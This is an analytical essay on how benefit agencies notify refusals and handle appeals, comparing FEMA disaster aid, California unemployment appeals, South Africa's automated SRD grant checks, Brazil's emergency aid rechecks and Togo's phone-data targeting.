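FEMA tells applicants its decision mainly by letter. The version it introduced in 2019 opened with an offer to explain why the applicant was not eligible, followed by the heading "ASSISTANCE NOT APPROVED". The letter included instructions for appealing but no statement that the decision could change. In a GAO readability test, its main sections scored at a twelfth-grade level.

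State, local and charity officials told GAO that some survivors stopped pursuing help because they took FEMA's letter for a final refusal. In North Carolina after Hurricane Florence, GAO's auditors met a woman who had angrily thrown away her FEMA letter after a fallen tree ruined her flooring and cabinets. FEMA staff explained to her that the agency had not refused her and that she needed to file an insurance claim first.

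The letters also left out the inspector's record of damage to each part of the home, which an applicant would need to dispute a damage finding. FEMA had this record in its computer system, but officials said that adding it would require changes to the system and could make the letters much longer. Applicants could ask for their files by phone, but GAO had found that up to 69% of daily calls went unanswered in the days after Hurricane Maria. A Texas charity helping people appeal reported delays in getting the files.

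FEMA had 90 days to answer an appeal, according to GAO's 2020 report, so a family that used the full 60-day filing period could wait five months for an answer. The agency says it simplified the appeals process in March 2024. A simpler process helps only survivors who know they can appeal, and GAO found in its April 2026 report that some survivors still misunderstood FEMA's letters.

GAO had recommended clearer letters in 2020, and FEMA revised them after holding focus groups, then revised them again in 2024. When FEMA needed insurance documents from survivors of Hurricanes Helene and Milton that autumn, its letter had "assistance not approved" in bold, then "not currently approved", then "no decision". Some recipients again thought FEMA had refused them. In January 2025 FEMA began using a version with a request to read carefully and an explanation near the top of what to send. FEMA officials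 still told GAO in May 2025 that first-time readers found the letters hard to understand. GAO does not report whether more people replied to the new version.

Survivors can now follow their applications online, and more than 239,000 had done so by January 2026. Those who need to speak to someone may have more trouble. On the worst day in the two weeks after Hurricane Milton, FEMA left 77% of calls unanswered. It answered 99% during the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, when it received far fewer calls. FEMA also ended its door-to-door visits in June 2025 and moved the staff to fixed sites. Officials in one state told GAO that home visits had helped people who were older or disabled, lived in rural areas, or had no phone or internet access.

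### Who appeals

It would be natural to expect that richer applicants appeal more often, but GAO found the opposite for 2016 to 2018.

| Applicants to FEMA's programme | Share who appealed | Share of appellants who won |
|---|---|---|
| Income below $10,000 | 5.7% | 32.4% |
| Income $50,000 and above | 2.5% | 28.5% |
| Homeowners | 5.0% | 32.9% |
| Renters | 1.5% | 18.6% |
| Under 25 | 1.5% | 27.7% |
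| 65 and older | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| US states | 3.0% | 26.7% |
| Puerto Rico | 5.3% | 37.4% |

Income mattered less than these figures suggest, because Puerto Rico had both low incomes and many appeals. Within the US states, 3.2% of applicants from the most economically vulnerable neighbourhoods appealed, compared with 2.5% from the least vulnerable, and the two groups won about equally often. Poorer applicants may also have had more to dispute. FEMA's own analysis of 4.8 million registrations from 2014 to 2018, which NPR obtained, found that the lowest-income renters got housing help 23% less often than better-off renters, and that the poorest homeowners received about half as much for rebuilding as higher-income ones (Michigan Public, 2021). Researchers said that repair costs could not explain the gap.

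The difference between homeowners and renters is larger and harder to explain. FEMA approved 47% of renters, only slightly above the average for all applicants, so fewer refusals do not explain why renters appealed less. Renters did have less to gain, with an average award of $1,675 compared with $4,184 for homeowners. Renters who appealed also won much less often. The overturn rate alone cannot show whether fewer of them had a good case or whether they found it harder to prove one, perhaps because a tenant without a written lease has little evidence to send.

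Language may be a stronger barrier than income. GAO used a federal index that ranks neighbourhoods by several kinds of vulnerability, one of which combines minority status and language. In the US states, applicants from the neighbourhoods ranked most vulnerable on that measure appealed 2.0% of the time and won 22.6% of their appeals, compared with 4.8% and 32.9% in the least vulnerable neighbourhoods. The index describes neighbourhoods, not individual applicants, and does not separate language from race. In Puerto Rico, where Spanish is the main language, the pattern was reversed, with more appeals from the neighbourhoods that the index ranked as more vulnerable.

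Free time is hard to measure, and most of the evidence about it comes from individual cases. In September 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, published an analysis of FEMA housing aid after Hurricane Helene. They followed two families in western North Carolina. Susie and Brian Hill, both teachers, received full pay for seven weeks while their schools were closed. When FEMA's payments for their home repairs stopped at about $22,000, Susie got more estimates, uploaded more documents and kept calling. By late November the family had received nearly the maximum of $42,500.

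Michelle Parker, a medical assistant, could take only a couple of weeks off work. She received $2,210 for two months' rent and spent months asking for more. She could have received another $7,500. Her husband died in June 2025. The next month, after floods in Texas, waits on FEMA's phone line grew to two or three hours, and she gave up.

The analysis covered the ten North Carolina counties where the largest share of households had received housing aid. In six of them, the lowest-income households received less than the highest-income ones. In Haywood County, where the Parkers lived, households earning more than $175,000 typically received $11,000, while those earning less typically received about $5,000. The reporters did not count appeals, so the gap could come from inspections, applications or the damage itself. FEMA pays only for basic repairs, which should limit the advantage of owning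 a larger house.

Buncombe County was an exception, since its poorest households typically received more than richer ones. It contains Asheville, where many regional charities are based and Pisgah Legal Services has had an office for decades. Help with forms and evidence may explain the difference, but Buncombe is also much more urban than its neighbours, and one county is weak evidence.

### California's overturned refusals

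Unlike FEMA, California's unemployment system sends appeals to a separate body, the California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board. Claimants can attend a hearing and bring new evidence, and they win more often than FEMA's applicants. The California State Auditor's *State High-Risk Audit Program* (2025) reports that in 2023 and 2024 the board changed more than 43% of the appealed issues in the claimant's favour. For 2017 to 2022, the auditor's 2023 report put the share at about half, while the 2025 report puts it at more than 40%. In March 2023 California had the third-highest reversal rate in the country.

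Years before the pandemic, in 2014, the California State Auditor found that the board sided with claimants in about 50% of first-level appeals. In 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office argued that the large number of successful appeals suggested the state was refusing many eligible workers. In discussing improper refusals, it estimated that between $500 million and $1 billion in benefits probably went unpaid each year.

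The Employment Development Department, which makes the first decisions, objects to this reading of the figures on three grounds:

- Claimants often give the board information that the department never had, so a reversal does not prove that the first decision was careless.
- Federal reporting rules count a partial change as a reversal. If the board reduces a penalty for a false statement but agrees that the claimant is ineligible, the case still adds to the overturn rate.
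- The 2023 and 2024 figures include complicated cases that the department had postponed during the pandemic.

The published 43% rate overstates wrongful refusals by an unknown amount because it combines people who won their benefits with people who only had a penalty reduced. A more useful report would count the two groups separately, and would also count the cases decided on new evidence.

The department's point about new information is less convincing. A person who meets the rules and receives nothing has been wrongly refused, even if no official was careless. The department may also be at fault for the missing information. The California State Auditor (2014) found that the department did not always gather the information it needed before refusing benefits. It also found that attending the hearing appeared to make a significant difference to the result, and that neither the department nor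 the board tracked why so many decisions were overturned. Practice may have improved since then. In December 2023 the department, which had previously relied on phone interviews, began letting claimants answer eligibility questions online at any hour.

A high overturn rate is as ambiguous as a low one, because it can result from poor first decisions, a review that is good at detecting errors, or both. A board that hears the claimant in person will probably identify more valid claims than an agency that reviews its own file, so California's higher rate does not show that its first decisions are worse than FEMA's. The two rates also use different units, since California counts issues and GAO's 30% figure is a share of people.

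California's appeals board is also slow. As of March 2025 it resolved fewer than 4% of first-level appeals within 30 days, while the federal standard is at least 60%.

### What a notice must contain

Whether anyone appeals depends first on the notice of refusal. A usable notice needs to give the specific reason, the record the agency relied on, the proof that would rebut it, and the deadline for appealing. The table gives an invented example of a worker whom a payroll file wrongly lists as employed.

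| Part of the notice | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reason | "We refused your claim for May because our records list you as employed." | The claimant can't tell a failed test from a missing paper |
| Record relied on | "Hill Road Bakery listed you in the payroll file of 31 March." | The claimant can't see that the record is old or belongs to somebody else |
| Proof that would answer it | "Send a dismissal letter, or a bank statement showing no wages since 1 April." | The claimant sends the wrong document and loses |
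| Deadline and how to reply | "You can still change this decision. Reply by 30 June by text, by post or at any of our offices." | The claimant takes the refusal as final or replies too late |

Many notices meet only part of this standard. SASSA hinted at a reason in its message to Mtshali, the tomato seller in Soweto, but did not identify the deposit. A man in Yancey County, North Carolina, told ProPublica he had realised that FEMA refused him because the birth date on his application was a year off. A notice showing both dates would have made the error obvious.

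A good notice affects both parts of the overturn-rate identity. Naming the right proof makes a well-founded appeal easier for reviewers to recognise, and naming the record shows correctly refused people that an appeal would probably fail. In the example of a million claims, 76,000 of the 88,000 appellants were ineligible. If a clearer notice persuaded half of them not to appeal, appeals would fall to 50,000 and the overturn rate would rise from about 14% to 24%, with no change in the software's accuracy. If the notice also encouraged more eligible people to appeal, the rate would rise further. An agency that treated the higher rate as bad news would have an incentive to keep its notices vague.

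The agency also has to ask for proof that people can obtain. After Hurricane Michael, many Floridians had lost the bills and leases that FEMA normally uses to confirm where somebody lived. As a last resort, FEMA can accept a written statement from the applicant of how long they lived there and why they have no documents. A notice should mention such an alternative, since the people who need it most are unlikely to know it exists.

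A stressed reader may miss the main point of a long letter, so an agency can put the reason, the record and the required proof on the first page and the rest in an attachment. It can do this even if it worries about the length of its letters, as FEMA did, or is reluctant to explain exactly how it detects fraud. If the only problem is a missing document, the letter should begin by asking for it, because an applicant who reads "ineligible" first may throw the letter away and let the 60 days pass.

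## What a second look must examine: South Africa and Brazil

A notice that names the right proof helps a claimant only if the reviewer may consider that proof. South Africa and Brazil both launched emergency grants in April or May 2020 and used software to compare applicants' identity numbers with government databases. From August 2021, South Africa barred applicants from adding evidence when they appealed. Brazil also handled most disputes by checking the databases again, but it updated many of them every month and, from June 2020, let people send documents to a public defender.

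### How South Africa checks a claim

The Social Relief of Distress grant began at R350 a month for unemployed adults with no income and no other grant. In the first year SASSA paid just under 5.7 million people a month, according to the Helen Suzman Foundation's *The Social Relief of Distress*. Researchers had estimated in April 2020 that 10 to 20 million people could be eligible.

Applicants entered their details on an electronic platform, and SASSA checked these against the databases of the home affairs department, the Unemployment Insurance Fund, the student aid scheme and the tax service. Twala cited affidavits from applicants who said SASSA had turned them down because their names were in one of these databases, without checking whether the entry was correct or why it was there. The state did not contradict them. Someone who has finished studying, or whose unemployment insurance has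 run out, can remain in such a database long after the payments stop.

The other check is bank verification, which compares the month's deposits with the income limit. In an undated notice, SASSA reported that refusals had risen sharply in August, when it added a bank test to the database checks. It also said it had agreed with the social development department to reconsider the test. The test still became a formal part of the rules in April 2022. If the bank result conflicted with the databases, the bank result overrode them.

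That order of priority makes some sense, because bank records are up to date and the databases often are not. If an old payroll file lists a woman as employed but her account received nothing this month, the bank result should get her the grant. But the same rule refuses a man who appears in no database if his account received R700 for his sister's rent. Some applicants share an account with relatives, so the test may count other people's money as theirs. Others have no account. Twala noted that the rules assumed everyone had one, although SASSA also paid people through their phones. In 2022 about 100,000 recipients got the grant that way, according to an official reply published by People's Assembly, a website that follows South Africa's Parliament.

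The April 2022 rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Applications fell from 15.8 million in March to 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. SASSA approved about 69% of applications in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied under the new rules. Those who did not apply had no refusal to appeal. Black Sash, a civil society organisation, challenged the lower limit in court, and the government settled by raising it to R624. By March 2023 applications had risen to 14 million, and SASSA approved 8.3 million of them, or 59%.

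### An appeal without new evidence

The minister's directives of August 2021 introduced an electronic appeal and barred applicants from submitting anything new. They also set an income limit of R595 that applied only on appeal, so an applicant with small earnings could apparently fail the original test and still win the appeal. When the grant moved into ordinary social assistance law in 2022, the regulations kept the bar on new evidence. Applicants have 90 days to appeal on the electronic platform. Members of an Independent Tribunal, whom the minister appoints, decide the case using only the information that SASSA had at the time of the application.

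The bar on new evidence would harm applicants less if they could send their evidence at the start, but the online form accepts only the information it asks for. Applicants also can't know which deposit or old record will count against them until they are refused, and by then the rules no longer let them respond.

The tribunal can therefore do little except repeat the checks. Roberts reports that this was one of the High Court's objections to the system. GroundUp's *Unemployed mothers and caregivers struggle to access Covid-19 grant* describes an example from Thokoza, east of Johannesburg. After the government changed the rules to let people who received a child support grant also get the emergency grant, mothers there said that SASSA still refused them, although they were unemployed and had no other income, and that their appeals failed too.

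SASSA suggests correcting the source database before the tribunal checks it again, but this works only if the body that maintains the database updates it in time.

By 30 September 2022 the tribunal had received 3,595,147 appeals about the emergency grant for the four months from April to July, according to the reply on People's Assembly. It had received only 2,591 about all other social grants, mostly disability grants. It had decided all 516,442 emergency grant appeals for June and none of the other three million. The reply does not include how many of the June appeals succeeded.

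SASSA refused roughly 2.5 million applications in April, and the tribunal received 1,165,369 appeals about them. If both figures cover the same claims, nearly half of the refused applicants appealed, compared with at most 9% of the people whom FEMA found ineligible. Appealing took little effort because it required no letter or documents, but as a result the appeal gave the tribunal very little information.

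### How many refusals are wrong

The campaigners' estimate that SASSA might be falsely rejecting 35% of eligible applicants comes from an October 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit and a team at National Treasury, the department that later defended the checks in court. The researchers inferred the figure from the age of the unemployment data, without re-examining refused claims. Twala reported the estimate as part of the campaigners' argument, not as a finding, but he did find that the databases kept many eligible people from getting the grant.

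Government figures from the same month point in a similar direction. The social development department reported that up to 9.4 million people qualified and 6.5 million were receiving regular payments, according to HeraldLIVE's *Here’s why more than 3-million South Africans* (2021). The gap is up to 2.9 million people, or 31% of those who qualified, although the department's Wiseman Magasela said SASSA's systems had missed at least 3.5 million. Both numbers may include people who never applied, so they do not measure wrongful refusals alone. Lindiwe Zulu, then the social development minister, accepted that the means test had wrongly excluded many applicants.

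These estimates date from before the formal bank test of April 2022, and there is less evidence about that test's errors. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, describes a survey of 900 people by the Institute for Economic Justice. The survey attributed 80% of refusals to bank verification, and the institute thought the test should have applied in only 24% of cases. The survey also found that only 10.3% of eligible respondents received the grant. That can't be typical of the whole country, where SASSA was approving about 8 million of an estimated 17 to 18 million eligible people, so the 80% figure may be unrepresentative too.

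These figures help to explain why the tribunal, by the campaigners' count, refuses 99% of appeals. The 2021 estimates make it unlikely that SASSA makes few mistakes. It is also hard to believe that almost none of the 1.2 million people who appealed for April 2022 had been wrongly refused, since appealing was so easy. The tribunal most likely fails to recognise good cases, as one would expect when it can't look at new evidence. An official count of appeals won and lost would test this explanation better.

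### The High Court's judgment on appeals

The state had conceded in the High Court that the appeal was too narrow, and Twala called for a complete rehearing. His order of 23 January 2025 requires less. It deletes the word "not" from a regulation that said an appellant "may not" submit evidence or information that SASSA did not already have. This gives applicants a right to send evidence, but the order does not require the tribunal to question them, explain its decision or make an independent judgment about a deposit. SASSA could comply with the order's wording by accepting a document and then running the same checks, though that would ignore the judge's reasoning.

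Treasury argued that a wider appeal would correct earlier mistakes, and the argument had some merit. A state that must decide millions of claims a month can't examine each one closely, and it is reasonable to do so only for people who object. But Twala thought that even a wider appeal would come too late, and he held the checks themselves unlawful because the state was using them to exclude eligible people. He called it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own databases, and pointed out that SASSA had called bank verification a "blunt instrument" in its own reports.

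He therefore struck out both the database checks and the bank test. He did not adopt the campaigners' milder alternative of suspending the bank test until SASSA fixed it. His order left in the regulations two ways of testing income that he considered legitimate, the applicant's own declaration and a screening questionnaire. If the order stands and the government does not replace the two checks, far fewer applicants should be refused and need to appeal, but there would be much less protection against false claims. The result would be close to the universal grant that Treasury had warned about.

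A better appeal would not help claimants whom SASSA had approved but not paid. The parties agreed that 10% to 15% of successful applicants did not receive their money each month. The state blamed early problems with the system and out-of-date bank or phone details. Twala declared the failure to pay unlawful and ordered SASSA to investigate the delays and produce a plan within four months. The state had asked for about two years to fix the problem.

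### The hearing of August 2026

The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. Roberts reports that the campaigners cited a 33% error rate in the databases and the 99% refusal rate on appeal. The 33% is close to the estimate they had used in the High Court, and both concern the databases, not the bank test. Treasury argued mainly about cost, estimating that raising the grant and the income limit as the campaigners wanted would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year.

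Damons reports that Judge Pieter Meyer asked the state why SASSA offices could not help people too poor to buy a cellphone. Judge Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown, when the government introduced online applications. Treasury's counsel pointed to self-help kiosks, email assistance, call centres and outreach programmes. Appeals are made on the same electronic platform as applications, so a person who struggles to apply online will also struggle to appeal.

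The judges reserved their decision and have not yet ruled. The government has extended the emergency grant until March 2028 while it prepares a permanent Basic Income Support policy to replace it. According to Damons, officials told Parliament that Treasury had insisted on waiting for the judgment before the policy went any further. The department designed the policy with the emergency grant's provisions in mind and would have to revise it if the court rules against those provisions.

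### Brazil's emergency grant

Brazil's Auxílio Emergencial (emergency aid) began under a law of 2 April 2020. It paid R$600 a month, or R$1,200 to women who supported a family alone, for three months, later extended to five. It was for adults with low family incomes who were informal workers, self-employed or out of work. They could not have a formal job, receive federal benefits other than the cash transfer programme Bolsa Família, or have had taxable income above R$28,559.70 in 2018.

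Dataprev, a state-owned data company, used software to decide the claims. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (2021), the national council that oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, records that Dataprev had processed more than 150 million requests by July 2020 and found about 66 million people eligible. The other 84 million were not all refused applicants, because Dataprev automatically checked everyone on the national social registry, including children. Many of the people it marked as ineligible also lived with somebody who received the grant. In its December 2020 figures, 27.7 million ineligible people were in families that received nothing, and about 24.6 million of them were adults.

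Old records were again a major cause of refusals. Preliminary figures from the ministry in charge of the grant, the Ministério da Cidadania, linked nearly half of refusals to the general social insurance scheme, which covers people in formal jobs. Andrea Esmeraldo, a federal judge, told the council that the main cause was an outdated national social insurance register. People who had lost formal jobs could therefore still appear to have them.

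In May 2020, Dataprev responded to a news report about soldiers, civil servants and middle-class young people who had improperly received the grant. According to its *Nota de esclarecimento* (2020), Dataprev and the ministry had processed 112.5 million requests in little more than 40 days, and the inconsistencies found up to then affected less than 1%. Because the company was responding to a report about improper payments, this figure is weak evidence about wrongful refusals, most of which nobody had yet had a chance to dispute.

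### Three channels and the evidence each accepted

The Ministério da Cidadania's *Fluxo de contestações e novas solicitações do Auxílio Emergencial* describes the three channels for contesting a refusal. Most people used the app or website of Caixa, the state-owned bank that paid the grant. Claimants who had made a mistake could submit a new application. Those who thought the government's information was wrong or out of date could press a button to contest it. Claimants could do each only once, and anyone who contested first could not apply again.

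Claimants sent no documents when they contested a decision. Dataprev waited for the next monthly update of its databases and checked the claim against them again, which could take up to 40 days. If the claim was still denied, Dataprev automatically checked it again the following month.

The app accepted contests only where newer data could change the answer. Claimants could contest a refusal for having a formal job, because the employment records changed monthly. They could not use the app to contest a refusal for being a public servant in the 2018 edition of RAIS, an annual file of employment records, because the file had no monthly update. The guide called this a definitive refusal. The more out of date a file was, the less chance a claimant had of challenging it through the app. The app also did not accept contests about a death record, elected office or income in 2018.

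The federal public defender, which gives free legal help, filled much of this gap. It signed an agreement with the ministry to prevent lawsuits, share the reasons for refusals and standardise how they settled disputes out of court. On 19 June 2020 the ministry issued an order specifying which refusals people could contest through the defender and what would disprove the reason for each. The service opened on 22 June. The defender's staff checked whether the documents answered the reason for refusal and entered the result in the grant's system, which could then approve the payment.

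| Reason for refusal | Proof that the defender could accept | Could the claimant contest it in the Caixa app? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a formal job | A social insurance record showing no pay in the last three months, a termination document, or evidence that the employer had closed | Yes |
| Receives unemployment insurance | The award letter, showing the last instalment | Yes |
| Is a public servant in the 2018 file | The official act ending the job, or a statement from the public body | No |
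| Has died | A photo or video of the claimant holding an identity document and giving the date, time and reason | No |
| Is under 18 | An identity card or driving licence, with a letter from the defender asking the tax authority to correct its record | No, but possible on Dataprev's website |
| Family income is too high | Left open until the ministry supplied details of the income | Yes |

The list sets out what claimants should send and what reviewers should accept, and it allows for records that employers and officials never closed. Bolivian workers who stayed on a pension fund's register after losing their income needed something like the test of whether a claimant has had no pay in the last three months. The entry for claimants under 18 also provides for correcting the error at its source, so that it does not affect the person's next claim.

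The last row shows the list's main weakness. The refusal message gave the reason as family income that was too high but did not identify the income, so neither claimants nor the defender knew what to disprove. The message for refusals based on a formal job also left out the employer's name, although those claimants could look up their own social insurance records.

The third channel, Dataprev's own website, accepted contests from people whom the databases listed as military personnel, workers on intermittent contracts or minors under 18. Here too, claimants pressed a button and sent no evidence.

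Between 23 April and 28 October 2020, Dataprev processed 2,416,021 contests, roughly one for every ten adults it had refused. The published results cover only some of these contests, so they don't give an overall success rate, which would show how well the repeated checks worked. The ministry announced that about 122,000 more people would be paid from 30 November, mainly people who had contested through the app or Dataprev's website since the summer, according to a notice reposted by CRCMA, an accountants' council. That batch equals about 5% of all the contests, and earlier batches would raise the share.

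### Running litigants' numbers through the databases again

People could also sue, and many did so without a lawyer in the federal small-claims courts. Court staff had a standard form on which claimants ticked the reason for refusal, and claimants attached the matching documents. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça gives totals between 152,000 and about 250,000 lawsuits, and attributes the uncertainty to late updates and to cases that courts had filed under the wrong subject. Small-claims cases took one year and nine months on average, while the original grant lasted five months.

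The council feared that lawsuits would overwhelm the courts, and it reached an agreement with the ministry and Dataprev to run litigants' claims again. The process had a weekly cycle:

1. Each of the five regional federal courts sent the council a spreadsheet with the case numbers and the litigants' tax numbers, which serve as identity numbers in Brazil.
2. The council's staff put the five files into one format and passed them to Dataprev.
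3. Dataprev compared the numbers with more than 33 databases and returned each person's status, with the reason for any refusal.
4. The courts added the result to each case. If the person was now eligible, the grant could be paid and a judge could close the case without deciding it.

Dataprev also reran all earlier batches every week in case anyone's status had changed. In November 2020 the council noticed that the same people appeared in several batches and changed its method to count each person once.

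By March 2021 Dataprev had rechecked over 170,000 people it had previously refused and found about 75,000 of them eligible, or roughly 43%. South African campaigners report a success rate of only 1%, although neither process looked at new documents. Much of the difference may come from how current the data was. Dataprev used files that had changed since the refusal, while South Africa's unemployment data in 2021 was one to two years old.

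But the 75,000 cannot all be counted as wrongful refusals. Some people may have lost a formal job after Dataprev first refused them and become eligible later. The council also says the agreement was meant to speed up payment to people whom Dataprev had already found eligible after they sued. In those cases, the court learned from the weekly check about a correction made elsewhere, perhaps because the claimant had also contested the refusal through the app.

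Judges who decided cases on the evidence also tended to side with claimants. The totals below combine the figures that the five courts sent to the council, which run to December 2020 or January 2021.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The government accepted the claim | 17,791 |
| The parties settled | 5,339 |
| The judge ruled for the claimant, fully or in part | 30,790 |
| The judge ruled against the claimant | 14,065 |

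Claimants won at least something in 69% of the cases that the government contested through to a ruling. The share rises to 79% when concessions and settlements are included. The table omits pending cases and more than 32,000 cases that judges closed without deciding who was right, which would include those of people whom Dataprev had meanwhile approved. Even so, the 30,790 rulings suggest that judges who had documents to review found many good claims that repeated database checks had not settled by then.

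### Did Brazil have an administrative review?

*O Auxílio Emergencial no Brasil* (2022), a study by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, criticises the programme for deciding claims without any human decision. It argues that there was no administrative way to have an automated decision reviewed, so people who wanted a human to look at their case mainly had to go to court. The council, by contrast, credits the administrative channels with keeping many disputes out of court. How far each account is right depends on the date and on what counts as a review.

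| From | Route | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2020 | Contest in the Caixa app | Updated databases |
| 22 June 2020 | Public defender | The claimant's documents |
| Late July 2020 at the latest | Contest on Dataprev's website | Databases, for three reasons only |
| August 2020 | Weekly check of people who had sued | More than 33 databases |

For the first two months the criticism is essentially correct. From 23 April claimants could contest a refusal, but only software reviewed it. People whose refusal was "definitive" could not contest it, and a court was the obvious place to take their documents.

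It is too strong to say that no administrative review existed after 22 June. Someone at the public defender's office could read a termination letter and get the refusal changed without a lawsuit. TCU's *Acórdão 1531/2021* (2021), a ruling by the federal audit court, counts payments that followed administrative contests as well as lawsuits.

The criticism still holds for many claimants after June, because the defender's service was hard to reach. When the service opened, the city news site São Paulo Secreto reported that it worked only online or by phone and covered only areas with a defender's office. TCU's *Terceiro relatório de acompanhamento especial das medidas de resposta à crise* (2020) recommended making more use of the country's social assistance offices as a place to contest refusals. Those offices and post offices did help people without internet access to apply, but Dataprev's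 December figures show only 11,312 people approved through post offices.

Late corrections could also cost people money in the next programme. In September 2020 the government created a further grant of R$300 a month until the end of the year. The council's crisis committee was concerned that the payment rules excluded people who had not received all five instalments of the original grant. That group might have included people whose wrongful refusals were overturned late. The council wrote to the ministry about this in March 2021 and had received no reply when it published its report.

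### What a repeated check can correct

The 43% success rate in the Brazilian lawsuits cannot be applied to all refused adults, because people who sue are a selected group. They have usually concluded that the refusal was wrong, and some had a lawyer or public defender who would have discouraged a hopeless case. Applying the rate to everyone Dataprev refused would give more than 10 million wrongful refusals. Counting only the 75,000 confirmed corrections gives about 0.3% of refused adults, which is certainly too low because it leaves out successful contests and everyone who gave up. The lawsuits are not enough to determine where the true figure lies between these extremes.

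Selection can also work the other way, because people without a phone, an address or identity papers were among the least likely to sue, and the grant was meant for many of them. To find the true rate, Dataprev would have had to draw a random sample of refused adults, run their numbers through the updated databases, and ask those it still refused for documents.

Rerunning claims on newer data can correct many refusals at little cost, without evidence from claimants. A government that has built this process for litigants could also apply it to everyone refused because of a record that has since changed, including people who never complained. This bulk correction would use the same eligibility rules as the original decision, so it should be no more open to fraud.

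Whether a second look corrects a wrong decision depends on whether the data has changed and whether it caused the error. The table shows what each kind of second look could correct in South Africa and Brazil.

| What the reviewer consults | Example | Errors it can correct | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same records | South African appeal, where nobody has updated the file | A fault in the original run | Old records; misread deposits |
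| Updated records | Caixa app; weekly check of litigants | Old records, once somebody updates them | Files without updates; misread deposits |
| Documents from a fixed list | Brazil's public defender | Old or mistaken records, including those in files without updates | Cases that the list does not foresee |
| Any relevant evidence, including an explanation | The rehearing that Twala described | All of these, if the claimant can support the explanation | A rule that is itself unfair |

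This suggests that South Africa could remove many wrongful refusals before anyone appealed by updating the unemployment and student aid files every month and then automatically rechecking everyone those files had excluded. That would also make the tribunal's work easier. But it would not help Mtshali, the tomato seller in Soweto, if SASSA refused her because of money her family had lent her. The deposits would still be in her bank record the next month, and somebody would have to ask her what they were for. Brazil's list of proofs would not have helped her either, because it did not specify how to show that a refusal for too much income was wrong.

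## Challenging a refusal that comes from a predictive score

A person refused because of a predictive score has much less to dispute than someone refused because of a specific record. If a deposit in Mtshali's bank account caused her refusal, somebody could at least ask her what the money was for. A woman whom a payroll file still lists as employed after she has lost her job can prove the error with a dismissal letter. In 2020 the government of Togo and its partners estimated how poor people were from their mobile phone use, and paid those whose estimated spending fell below a limit. An estimate that a woman lives on $1.60 a day can be calculated correctly from accurate phone records and still be wrong about her, and she has no document that shows what she lives on.

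Even statisticians find that figure hard to establish. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey in which Togo's statistics office interviewed households for about three hours each and recorded more than 200 kinds of spending. A refused claimant could not send an agency comparable evidence.

### Three things a claimant can contest

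A claimant can dispute the data behind a score, the model or cut-off that turned the data into a refusal, or the outcome for their own household. Each challenge requires different proof and has a different remedy.

| What the claimant contests | Example | Proof | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input data | "My brother made those calls." | A record or statement showing whose data it is, or that it is old | Correct the data and calculate the score again |
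| The model or its cut-off | "The model makes people in fishing villages look richer than they are." | Scores compared with measured need for many households | Change the model or cut-off and rescore everybody |
| The outcome | "The calls are mine, but I have no income." | An interview, a home visit or documents about this household | Pay this household and leave the model alone |

Disputes over data are the most like disputes over an ordinary database error. Togo attached each score to a SIM card, so the score did not always describe one person. *Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023), a case study by the government and the World Bank, reports that 22% of SIM cards had more than one user. One person's calls could raise another's estimated spending, much as a relative's deposits could make an applicant fail South Africa's bank test.

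A household cannot show that a model is faulty from its own case alone, because every model makes some mistakes. Proof requires a pattern of errors across many people, which usually takes a survey. Some weaknesses, such as outdated data, are easier to spot. Aiken and colleagues found that when the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of chosen people who were among the poorest dropped by 10% to 14%. A campaign group would need to know only the date of the data to raise this objection.

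The cut-off often depends on the budget. The rural phase of Togo's programme had money for 29% of people in the eligible areas, although Lawson and colleagues put rural poverty at 58.8%. A claimant could therefore prove that she was poor and still be refused. She would in effect be asking for a larger budget, or for smaller payments to more people, and an appeal reviewer can't grant either. The funder sometimes can. Raftree's *Data Responsibility and Digital Remote Targeting During COVID-19* explains that GiveDirectly, the American charity that paid for the rural phase, could raise the limit as donations came in and pay people who had missed out.

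In Huang and Grote's medical example of a disputed outcome, a model predicts that a vegan man has a high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But the man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron. The prediction is wrong for him, though his data are right and the model is accurate on average. In Togo, a widow who often phoned a son abroad might have looked better off than she was, since Lawson and colleagues list international calls as a sign of wealth. If the son had lost his job and stopped sending money, her phone records would still have been correct, but the prediction would have been wrong.

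### A household just below the cut-off

Suppose an agency scores households from 0 to 100 for need and pays those with 60 or more, and it refuses a family of four that scores 58.

If the family shares a SIM card with a brother who runs a shop, the agency can remove his mobile payments from the data and recalculate the score. It rises to 63, which makes the family eligible. If a survey shows that the model scores fishing villages four points too low on average, the agency can add four points to every score in those villages, which brings the family to 62. If neither the data nor the model needs correcting, the score stays at 58. An interviewer may still find that the family has sold its tools and lives on less than the programme's limit, and the agency can pay it on that evidence. An agency that only accepts corrections to data would reject the appeal in this last case because the family's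 records are accurate.

The cut-off also separates households more sharply than the evidence supports. Suppose that in the survey, 50% of households scoring 60 to 64 are poor enough to qualify, as are 45% of those scoring 55 to 59. Interviewing 1,000 refused households from the 55 to 59 group would then find about 450 eligible ones. If only 5% of households scoring under 20 qualify, 1,000 interviews in that group would find about 50. An agency with few interviewers should start near the cut-off, but let households with very low scores ask for an interview too. Freiesleben and colleagues would also accept disagreement between equally good models as a ground for reversal, so a second, equally good model that gave this family 62 would help its appeal.

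### How Togo chose recipients

Togo launched the Novissi programme, named after the Ewe word for solidarity, on 8 April 2020. It first paid informal workers in areas under lockdown, using the voter register to check each applicant's occupation and home. Debenedetti (2021), in *Togo’s Novissi Cash Transfer*, reports 1.63 million registrations and 819,972 recipients by March 2021. That test was a rule, and an applicant could have shown that the register had the wrong occupation. Occupation was much less useful in the countryside, where people's jobs varied too little to separate them. For the rural phase, which began in November 2020, academic researchers supplied a two-step method:

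1. They estimated wealth from satellite images and other map data for squares about 2.4 kilometres across, and used the results to rank Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. The programme covered the poorest 100, and later the poorest 200.
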